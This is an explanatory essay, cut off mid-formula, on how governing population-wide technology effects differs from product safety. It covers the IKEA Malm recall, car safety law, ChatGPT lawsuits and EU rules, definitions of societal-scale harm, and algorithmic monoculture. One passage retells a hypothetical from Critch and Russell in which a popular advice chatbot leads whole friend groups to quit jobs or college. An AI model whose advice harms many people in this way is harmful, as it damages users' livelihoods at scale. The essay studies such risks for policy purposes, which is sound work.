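# Societal-scale technologies: how governing population-wide effects differs from product safety

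## How product safety works and what it assumes

Product safety is the law and practice meant to keep each unit of a product, used as expected, from injuring its user or a bystander. It developed around products such as furniture, toys and cars. A societal-scale technology affects a large population, including people who do not use it, though proposed definitions differ. People who work on governing artificial intelligence disagree over whether such technologies need their own safety rules and who should decide whether a company may deploy one.

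OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT fits both descriptions. As a product, it may harm the person using it. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists claims including product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and Tech Justice Law (2026) says that the suits involve the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, not findings, but they take a long-established form, in which a company is sued over an injury that its product allegedly caused a user.

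ChatGPT may also affect a young woman who never uses it. Her school may stop setting essays as homework because her classmates use it, campaigns in her district may use it to produce thousands of messages, and employers may hire fewer beginners. There is some evidence for the effect on hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, after controls for shocks to individual firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. An August 2026 update pointed in the same direction, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The 16% figure covers generative AI as a whole, and nobody can say how much of it is due to ChatGPT.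 The study was also observational, so other causes may account for some of the decline.

### One dresser, three tools

Product safety relies mainly on three tools. A standard sets how a product must perform before it is sold. A recall takes back or repairs units that people already own. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The Malm, a chest of drawers that IKEA sold in the United States from 2002 to 2016, was subject to all three, though not neatly in that order.

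IKEA's Malm chest of drawers did not meet the furniture industry's voluntary stability standard, and it could tip over onto a child if it wasn't anchored to a wall. After two toddlers died this way in 2014, IKEA offered customers free anchoring kits. Consumer groups objected that anchors should back up a stable dresser, not replace one, as Tri States Public Radio's *Ikea Reaches $46 Million Settlement Over Death Of Toddler* (2020) recounts. Another child died in February 2016. Around the same time, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) identified a previously uncounted death from September 2011, which it included in its recall notice that June.

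The recall covered about 17.3 million units in the United States, according to CPSC's *IKEA Reannounces Recall of MALM and Other Models of Chests and Dressers* (2017), which revised an earlier, larger figure. Owners could choose between a refund and a free wall-anchoring kit, but reaching them was difficult. In May 2017, eleven months after the recall, two-year-old Jozef Dudek died in California after pulling a three-drawer Malm onto himself. His parents had bought it in 2008 and, according to their lawyer, never received a recall notice. By the time IKEA announced the recall again that November, CPSC had reports of eight child deaths involving the recalled furniture.

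The Dudeks sued, and IKEA settled for $46 million, on top of the $50 million it had agreed to pay three other families in 2016. Consumer Reports' *Ikea's $46 Million Settlement in Furniture Tip-Over Death Sends Message to Companies* reports that lawyers attributed the size of the later settlement largely to IKEA's failure to promote its recall. The family's lawyer also said that IKEA had committed to wider outreach to owners. The lawsuit thus helped fix a weak recall by putting pressure on IKEA to carry it out properly.

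The binding standard came last, after Congress passed a law on furniture tip-overs in December 2022. The commission then voted three to one to make an updated version of the industry standard mandatory (CPSC, 2023). A chest must now stay upright on carpet, with its drawers loaded and several of them open, and under a simulated child of up to 60 pounds. Commission staff had by then counted 234 deaths since 2000 from tip-overs of clothing storage furniture of all makes, including the deaths of 199 children. According to CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*, the rule applies only to units manufactured after 1 September 2023, so it does not cover older chests still in use.

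### What the tools take for granted

All this worked on the Malm, slowly, because five things were true of it, or nearly true.

The IKEA chest was an identifiable product. Since 1996 IKEA had marked its chests with its name, the model and the date of manufacture, so an owner could check whether the recall applied. The user had chosen the product, since a parent had bought the chest and could return it or screw it to the wall. The toddlers had no such choice, but product safety has long covered people like them. The harm could be traced to a defect, because investigators could find the chest on top of the child and a laboratory could test whether it tipped. The maker could fix the defect, for instance with a deeper bottom drawer or more weight near the floor. IKEA did eventually redesign the line, though the Dudeks' lawyer called the result only "marginally better". Finally, a chest could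 do no more harm once IKEA had collected it.

The suits against OpenAI rest on the same five assumptions and fit them reasonably well. They involve a named service, a person who used it, an alleged design flaw, and a company that can change the design or switch the service off. Proving what caused a suicide is much harder than proving what harm a falling dresser caused, but courts at least know what kind of causal link to look for.

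The fall in entry-level employment fits almost none of product safety's assumptions. Many companies' models contribute to it. A person who misses out on a job may never have used any of these models, since it was the employer who chose to use them. The models may not be defective either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and there the software is doing what its buyers want. A developer that made its model more reliable could deepen the effect. If one company withdrew its chatbot, employers could switch to a competitor's or keep the smaller teams they had got used to.

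Whether job displacement is a safety problem depends on which harms should count, and the design of standards, recalls and liability doesn't determine that. One can reasonably argue that it isn't a safety problem, since machines have long displaced some workers and helped others, and few people would call a loom unsafe because it put a weaver out of work.

### How car safety widened

The boundary of product safety can also change. For the first half of the twentieth century, Americans concerned about road deaths focused on roads and drivers. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time*, an official Federal Highway Administration history, that safety advocates often called the driver the "nut behind the wheel". Car makers supported better roads and driving while building bigger and faster cars. Ford promoted safety features in 1956, but the model sold badly, and the industry concluded that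 safety did not sell.

The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this arrangement in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. Nader argued that in a crash the car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. A driver may be to blame for the first collision, but the harm from the "second collision" depends on steering columns, dashboards and belts, which are the manufacturer's responsibility. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that people would always make mistakes, look out of the window or drive drunk, and that a crashworthy car gave them, and whoever they hit, a "second line of defense". General Motors had hired private detectives to find information that would discredit him. When that came out, the company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller.

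Within months, Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which defines vehicle safety as protection against both unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. The second part wrote Nader's concern with the "second collision" into law. The Act required the government to set minimum performance standards, and manufacturers to certify that they met them and to give notice of defects. It also preserved liability, so a company that complies with every standard can still lose in court.

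A companion law dealt with highways. William Haddon, the physician who ran both programmes, treated crashes as an epidemiologist treats disease, with a host (the person), an agent (the vehicle) and an environment (the road), each of which could be changed before, during or after a crash. According to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review from the US public health agency, cars then gained head rests, energy-absorbing steering wheels and safety belts, and roads gained guardrails, better lighting and breakaway poles. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, but that period begins four decades before the laws, so they can't explain the whole decline. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the vehicle standards, which the agency now sets, prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, at a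 cost of roughly $1 trillion against $17.3 trillion in benefits. NHTSA is evaluating its own standards, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were off by a good deal. However, US road deaths rose 22.9% from 2010 to 2022, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a later article with nearly the same title as the CDC's.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this history to AI. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The car industry's old formula for safety was the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering meant roads, and education and enforcement were about drivers, so the formula left out everything that car makers controlled. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers draw the boundary of safety just as conveniently when they treat a benchmark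 score as proof of safety, or when they leave a human to supervise a system and then blame that human. In 2018, an Uber automated car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

Their main claim is that a reliable system is not necessarily safe, because it can do harm even when every component meets its specification. One healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were watching for bias. Greater accuracy can even increase harm, for example when better image recognition makes surveillance more effective.

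Kroll and colleagues frame this argument around cars but draw most of their evidence from Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and other failures. In these they find recurring faults such as permanent haste, suppressed bad news and blame pushed down to operators. Most of these cases are in the paper because they ended badly, so they show how such faults can lead to disaster but not how often organisations with the same faults avoid it. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" as such, and argue for assessing a deployed system together with its operators, managers and incentives. This extends safety well beyond the product and again raises the question of which losses count, which they want to open to democratic discussion.

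### Costs to outsiders, and who decides

Car safety also shows the limits of even a widened form of product safety. The weight of a car creates an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Research published in Access Magazine, based on more than ten million accident reports from eight US states, found that when the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the probability of a death in the struck vehicle rose by 40 to 50%. The heavier car protected its own occupants by about as much as it endangered the others, so the extra weight buyers paid for gave no net protection across the whole fleet. Collisions between two heavy cars were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones.

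A heavy car can endanger people without being defective. It may pass every federal test, which leaves a regulator with nothing to recall, and the people it endangers have few ways to get compensation. The researchers recommend a petrol tax or a per-mile fee that rises with weight. Either would act on the total weight of vehicles on the road without requiring anyone to find a defect.

Shared software adds a problem of scale. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu et al., 2025), a workshop report, contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make unsafe choices because of the same flaw in their decision-making. Such a flaw is still a defect that a recall could remove, but it can do more harm before anyone notices.

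Standards, recalls and liability all let a maker sell a product without prior approval. A US car company, for example, certifies its own compliance and starts selling. Approval regulation instead requires the developer to prove its case to an authority before it may sell or operate, as drug companies must with clinical trials. This delays good products as well as bad ones.

The right form of regulation depends partly on whether a company is releasing a system, widening its use, or withdrawing it. Approval regulation governs release, and recalls govern withdrawal. Liability applies at every stage, but the company pays only later, if at all. Product safety rules barely address wider use, which is sensible for furniture. IKEA needed no new permission to go from its first Malm chest to its millionth, because each extra chest put one more household at risk without making the others less safe.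 A chatbot may be different. If its effects on schools, elections or jobs depend on how many people use it, then going from a thousand users to a hundred million is itself a safety decision, and ordinary product rules leave that decision to the maker alone.

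## Proposed definitions of societal-scale technology

If expanding a technology from a thousand users to a hundred million can be a safety decision, regulators need a way to tell which technologies this applies to. Researchers and legislators have proposed several definitions. These differ even on whether ordinary technologies such as cars count, mostly because they were written for different purposes.

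### Built from society, or affecting it

Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, gives the broadest definition. An artefact or system counts as societal-scale technology if its makers developed it "based on interactions with society", or if it "impacts society once deployed". Cooper defines society as groupings of people across political, economic, geographical and cultural boundaries. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, meet both conditions because developers train them on text from people across these boundaries, and the finished products affect people across them too.

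The definition is too broad because it joins its two conditions with "or", so a technology needs to meet only one of them, and neither has a minimum size. IKEA sold the Malm chest of drawers to millions of households of every kind, so the chest affected society, and a company that studies how families use its furniture is arguably developing its next chest from interactions with society. Bread, bicycles and paperback novels would also qualify. Replacing "or" with "and" doesn't help much, because it excludes technologies that plainly belong, such as leaded petrol. Chemists added the lead to stop engines knocking and needed no data about society to do it, yet the fumes reached almost everyone.

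Cooper probably didn't need a more precise definition, because it only had to cover language models. The paper is a short appeal to researchers who study how people interact with computers, asking them to help the public deliberate about these models. Its more useful contribution is a distinction between direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, and indirect stakeholders, who may never use it but are affected by other people's use. Cooper's example is a school where pupils use ChatGPT and teachers have to deal with the results.

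### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from harm instead of technology. They call a harm societal-scale when it occurs at the level of a whole society, for example by damaging the financial system or global supply chains. Harms to individuals or groups also count if they are "sufficiently widespread", but Critch and Russell give no threshold.

Their aim was to sort such harms from AI so completely that none would fall outside the scheme. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw a "fault tree" that starts with the failure they want to avoid and branches until it covers every way of getting there. In the AI version, five yes-or-no questions lead to six types of harm:

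1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". Examples are a laboratory leak and a surprisingly addictive open-source product.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected", as when a popular product creates problems and partly solves them, but only for its own users.
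4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, in which creators pursue profit or influence and knowingly let pollution, misinformation or mental illness follow.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is their example of Type 1. The failure came from the interaction of trading algorithms built by many companies, not from one firm's product. It took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

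Elsewhere they rely heavily on invented stories, which can show how a harm might happen but not how likely it is. In one Type 2 story, a free advice chatbot does well in a six-month trial and then becomes so popular that more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often suggests getting some distance from sources of stress, and when several friends receive the same advice, they take it much more seriously than the trial users did. Whole groups leave their jobs or colleges together. This didn't happen in the trial because its users didn't include whole groups of friends.

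Critch and Russell conclude that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on how many copies of it are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park will be too crowded for any of them to have one.

The types call for different remedies. Auditing companies one at a time may not catch a Type 1 harm, which arises between them, so Critch and Russell want at least one institution to monitor how systems from many companies interact. They favour addressing Type 4 harms through continual examination of each company's effect on people, similar to the scrutiny that food and drug companies face.

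The tree is of limited use as a definition because it sorts harms that someone has already judged to be societal-scale. The sorting also depends on what the creators knew and wanted, which outsiders often can't establish, so Types 3 and 4 may look identical to them. A harm's type can also change with how broadly one describes the technology. OpenAI is clearly accountable for ChatGPT, but no single group is accountable for generative AI, so the decline in entry-level hiring could be Type 1 or, for OpenAI's share of it, Type 3 or 4. Critch and Russell accept that a scheme can be exhaustive and still worthless, such as one that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

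### Acute and structural harm

*Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) distinguishes acute from structural harm by how the harm builds up. An acute harm is injury or damage over a short period through "the discrete action of one individual (or system) on another individual". A structural harm develops over time, "via exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems", and affects a defined population.

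Lubin and Gilbert wrote mainly about social media, where companies employ moderators to judge individual posts. Moderation partly works for acute harms such as threats, harassment and copyright infringement. It can do much less about structural harms, in which they include discrimination, reduced belief in institutions and damage to mental health. If the design of a feed makes millions of teenagers slightly more anxious, for example, there may be no post for a moderator to delete. They therefore want limits on product design, based on measurements of population health.

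The distinction helps explain how a serious harm can be invisible in each case. Critch and Russell illustrate this with lead in food. No single meal contains enough lead for the eater to notice, but it slowly damages people's mental health, and if enough people are affected, institutions that depend on them may stop working properly.

However, the distinction ties speed to breadth by defining acute harm as fast and falling on one person, and structural harm as slow and falling on many. A reactor accident can harm many people quickly, so it fits neither definition neatly. Lubin and Gilbert are also inconsistent about whom structural harm can reach. Their glossary refers to a population, but when they compare the two kinds of harm, they describe structural harm as the aggregate effects of products "on users in a society", which, read literally, excludes people who don't use the products.

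### Forty-five million users

A company has to know whether a rule applies to it, so legislators need a more precise test than "sufficiently widespread". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online services, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These duties include assessing and reducing the systemic risks a service creates. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust the number if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%, so the threshold roughly measures how much of society a service reaches. A Commission review in November 2025 found the threshold still fit for purpose, according to a trade body's summary, European Outdoor Group's *Commission evaluates the Digital Services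 Act’s interaction with other EU laws*.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", and Reddit and Roblox "very large online platforms", under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to fall under these rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

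According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026. That is more than three times the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, give a figure of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025.

ChatGPT was harder to classify because the DSA has no category for chatbots. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results in any format. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web to answer a prompt. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the description.

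The search engine label may not cover chat, which is most of what people do with a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million search users are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should now apply if someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not if the same person talks over whom to vote for, although that conversation seems more likely to change a vote. Users can't easily tell whether the DSA applies to what they are doing, because ChatGPT searches automatically when a query seems to need it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of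 queries.

The gap could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, so it has regulated only part of an app before. The size of the gap will depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI once the duties begin in January 2027.

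Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for counting every ChatGPT user because, in their view, a model that answers from its training serves the same purpose for the user as a search engine. This is sensible policy, but it stretches the law, since the DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to "indexed" information and a trained model has no index in the ordinary sense. They reply that models retrieve some facts in a way that works like an index, and that a strict reading would put form over substance.

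They also thought ChatGPT was partly a platform, because paying users can build custom versions of it and publish them for others. But platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload, and Stan argues that calling the whole service a platform would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content. The classification also depends on whether a chatbot is offered on its own or as part of another service, even though the same model could have the same effect on voters either way. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

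Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, linked the three designations to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". However, the legal threshold is based on the number of users rather than on impact. Someone who can't find a first job because employers use ChatGPT is not among the 159.1 million unless they use its search function themselves. The case for counting users is that companies can do it and regulators can check it, whereas there is no agreed way to count the people a chatbot affects indirectly.

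### 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models as well as the products built on them. A company can finish training a model long before the public uses it, so a threshold based on user numbers may take effect too late. The Act instead uses systemic risk, which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. According to *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), systemic risk in finance usually means that connected failures could bring down the whole financial system.

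That review started with 1,781 documents, kept 86, and grouped the systemic risks they describe into 13 categories, including loss of control over AI, discrimination, disruption of the labour market and harm to animals. The reviewers didn't judge whether the risks were plausible. Their catalogue mainly shows that academics use the term for almost any large harm. The Act's wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers only risks that come from high-impact capabilities. If employers replace beginners with cheap, unremarkable software, the harm may spread just as far, but it probably isn't a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

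Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, places a model in the regulated class if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's 2024 text, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this figure as technology develops. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

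Measuring computation has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before release, but the figure does not indicate how many people will use the model. The presumption applies equally to two identically trained models, even if one has ten users and the other has a hundred million. A smaller model falls below the threshold even if half the population consults it every day.

The Act's drafters wrote that systemic risks grow with both capabilities and reach, in an explanatory passage quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. When the Commission designates a model by decision, it weighs a list of criteria that begins, in Springlex's *Annex XIII*, with the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation. The Commission can also consider how many businesses and individuals use the model,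 under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Reach therefore counts only if the Commission assesses a particular model.

The Act has another gap, for models used only inside the company that makes them. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as Springlex reproduces it, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model can pass 10²⁵ operations and still fall outside the definition while its maker uses it only for research. It's less clear whether the exclusion still applies if the company relies on the model every day to run its business.

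### Six cases

From left to right, the table applies Cooper's definition, Critch and Russell's tree, Lubin and Gilbert's distinction, and the two EU thresholds to the same six cases. This is a fair test of the ideas behind them, because a good account of societal-scale technology should fit older examples such as leaded petrol too, even though nobody wrote these definitions with it in mind and neither EU threshold legally applies to it.

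| Case | Built from society, or affects it | Type of societal-scale harm | Acute or structural | 45 million monthly users | 10²⁵ training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, both | Type 3 or 4; Type 1 for effects it shares with rivals | Both | Yes, by its EU search users | Depends on the model behind it |
| Family car | Yes | None for one crash; Type 1 for effects of all makers' cars | Acute in a crash; structural for exhaust fumes | All cars together, but no single model | No |
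| Leaded petrol | Yes, by its effects | Type 1, 3 or 4, depending on who knew what | Structural | Counts drivers only | No |
| Vaccine | Yes | None, unless it does widespread harm | Acute, for a rare bad reaction | Few users in any one month | No |
| Nuclear plant | Yes | Type 3 or 4 after a major accident | A major accident fits neither | Counts customers, not neighbours | No |
| Frontier model used only inside its laboratory | Yes, by its training data | Type 2 if it leaks unexpectedly | None yet | No | Yes if large enough, but exempt during research |

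Every case meets Cooper's definition, so the definition can't separate them. Even the laboratory model qualifies, because its makers trained it on society's text.

User counts measure societal scale least well for the older technologies. Lead from car exhaust reached people who had never driven, and a count of motorists omits them. A family living near a reactor may buy its electricity elsewhere, so a count of the reactor's customers would miss it. Most people get a given vaccine only once or a few times, so it has few monthly users. By slowing the spread of disease, many vaccines also protect people who never get them.

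The vaccine is also a problem for the harm-based approaches, because neither Critch and Russell's nor Lubin and Gilbert's covers a technology whose main effect on a population is good. A definition that applies only once there is harm can't help a country decide whether to vaccinate most of its population, even though that decision affects nearly everyone, including people who refuse the vaccine.

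Whether a technology is societal-scale depends largely on the unit being assessed. It makes little sense to ask this about "the car" without saying whether one means a single vehicle, a model or the whole fleet. A single car endangers the people around it. A national fleet pollutes the air, and as buyers choose heavier cars, they put everyone else on the road at greater risk.

The hardest case is the laboratory model, which nobody outside the company uses. It may never affect anyone else, but it could through a leak, an accident or a release, and a rule based on present effects would then apply too late. Of the two EU thresholds, only the one for computation could identify such a model in advance, but the exclusion for research then exempts it.

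In all six cases, the technology affects, or could affect, many people who don't use it, for better or worse. This criterion takes Cooper's idea of indirect stakeholders and adds a minimum number of people and possible future effects. The Malm doesn't fit because, although the toddlers it endangered hadn't chosen it, they were at risk only in homes that had one.

In most of the cases, the effect also depends on total use, so a test of one unit or one user won't reveal it. This is true of chatbots, leaded petrol, vaccines and heavy cars, but not of nuclear plants, since a single reactor can contaminate a region. Dependence on total use therefore can't be part of the definition, although it matters a great deal for how to test a technology.

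The word "could" weakens the feature that fits all six. It is needed to include the laboratory model, but it means somebody has to judge how likely and how large a future effect must be before a technology counts. Neither EU threshold can replace that judgement. The number of users and the amount of computation are easier to measure, though, so they can help a regulator decide which technologies to examine first.

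## Theoretical arguments that population harm differs from harm per user

Multiplying a technology's harm per user by its number of users can give a misleading estimate of its harm to a population. If this calculation were always reliable, a regulator could estimate the total harm by testing the technology on a few thousand people. Theorists in several fields have found ways for it to mislead, most of them without AI in mind. Some of their arguments show only that the harm is hard to see, while others show that the calculation itself can give the wrong answer.

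### Small risks to many people

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in papers of 1981 and 1985 that a small risk to many people can cause more illness than a large risk to a few. In the figures he used for one example, Down's syndrome, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and at least 13 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 and over. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, and so had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had 1% of all babies and 13% of those with the condition.

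Rose concluded from this that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing almost nothing for any one person who takes part, which he called the prevention paradox. For example, most people who wear a seat belt all their lives never need it.

The same arithmetic means that a trial can miss a harm that affects many people. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year. With 100 million users, that is 10,000 people a year, but a year-long trial with 2,000 users would have an 82% chance of finding no cases. The risk to each user would also be too low to give them much reason to stop using it.

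Rose's pattern holds for some conditions but not others. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population for 29 years in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* and found that most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk. However, when most cases come from a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient, according to *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking. If a chatbot's serious harms fall mostly on a small number of vulnerable users, protecting those users may achieve more than redesigning the product for everyone.

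Rose also pointed out that a cause can be hard to detect when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the two groups. Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

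When nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers have few non-users to compare with users. Those non-users may also be affected, as when a pupil who doesn't use the technology attends a school that has stopped setting essays because of it. Researchers can instead compare whole towns or countries, as Marmot suggests doing with villages with and without clean water. But such comparisons risk the "ecological fallacy", drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. For example, if a country has many smokers and a lot of lung cancer, the people with cancer might not be the smokers.

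Rose's argument still only multiplies individual harm by the number of people exposed. It explains why people underestimate the total, but not why the total would differ from the sum of individual harms. It also depends on small exposures doing some harm, so it fails if most people stay below a safe threshold. The argument applies to remedies as well as hazards. Rose cited a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, through fatal complications in about one person per 1,000 each year. A safety feature that reaches 100 million users deserves the same scrutiny for rare harms.

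### When every lender makes the same mistake

The same total harm can also be distributed differently across a population. Suppose 10 million creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject a given person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three lenders use the same model, anyone rejected by one will also be rejected by the other two.

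| Wrongful rejections per person | People affected, independent errors | People affected, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,353,750 | 0 |
| Two | 71,250 | 0 |
| All three | 1,250 | 500,000 |
| Total rejections | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |

Each lender's error rate is 5% in both columns, so a regulator who audited the lenders one at a time would see no difference. The shared model wrongly rejects fewer people, since 1.4 million applicants get at least one undeserved rejection when errors are independent. It is worse only because a third rejection does much more damage than the first. An applicant can try another bank after one rejection but can't buy the house if every bank refuses.

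*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gave this pattern its first mathematical definition, calling it "outcome homogenization". It also points out that universal rejection is sometimes right, as with would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern in practice. Among people who applied to ten positions, one vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

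Full independence is unrealistic, since lenders see similar credit records and share many prejudices. Suppose the three lenders effectively make a single decision for one applicant in ten and decide independently on the rest. This small overlap raises the number of people with nowhere to borrow from 1,250 to about 51,000. Moving from this more realistic market to a single shared model therefore multiplies the number by about ten instead of 400.

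Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They consider firms with a fixed number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, one person misses out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one can change who that is. When all rankings are equally likely, each applicant's chance of missing out is one in three whether the firms share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible orders) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders).

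They think lending works roughly the same way, because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend. The example above assumes no such limit. With independent errors, 498,750 more people get a loan than with a shared model, and if lenders can't raise the money for those loans, other borrowers will go without.

This weakens the lender example considerably, but it doesn't apply where nothing is rationed. If three hospitals use the same model to read scans, a patient whose tumour it misses can't get a useful second opinion from the other two, and no other patient gains from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The argument from correlated failure is therefore stronger for diagnosis, or for fraud filters that close bank accounts, than for loans and jobs, where people most often apply it.

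### A better algorithm, worse decisions

The lenders' shared model was no more accurate than the separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that even when a shared algorithm is more accurate, the firms using it can make worse decisions overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters judge independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

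In a simplified example of the mechanism, three people apply for a job, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A recruiter identifies the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm works the same way but identifies the outstanding applicant 70% of the time.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Chance that either firm does |
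|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| One uses each | 54.2% with the algorithm, 40.8% with the recruiter | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 90% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Two recruiters give the outstanding applicant two separate chances, but if the shared algorithm ranks that person last, both firms miss out. The best overall result would come if one firm used the algorithm and the other used a recruiter, but neither firm wants to use the recruiter.

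Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this doesn't depend on one lucky set of numbers. Start with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses it would rather have its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is worth more than a copy of the rival's. Now improve the algorithm until that firm has no preference. If both firms use the algorithm at this point, their combined result is

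W(both algorithm) = U(first) + U(second, after algorithm)

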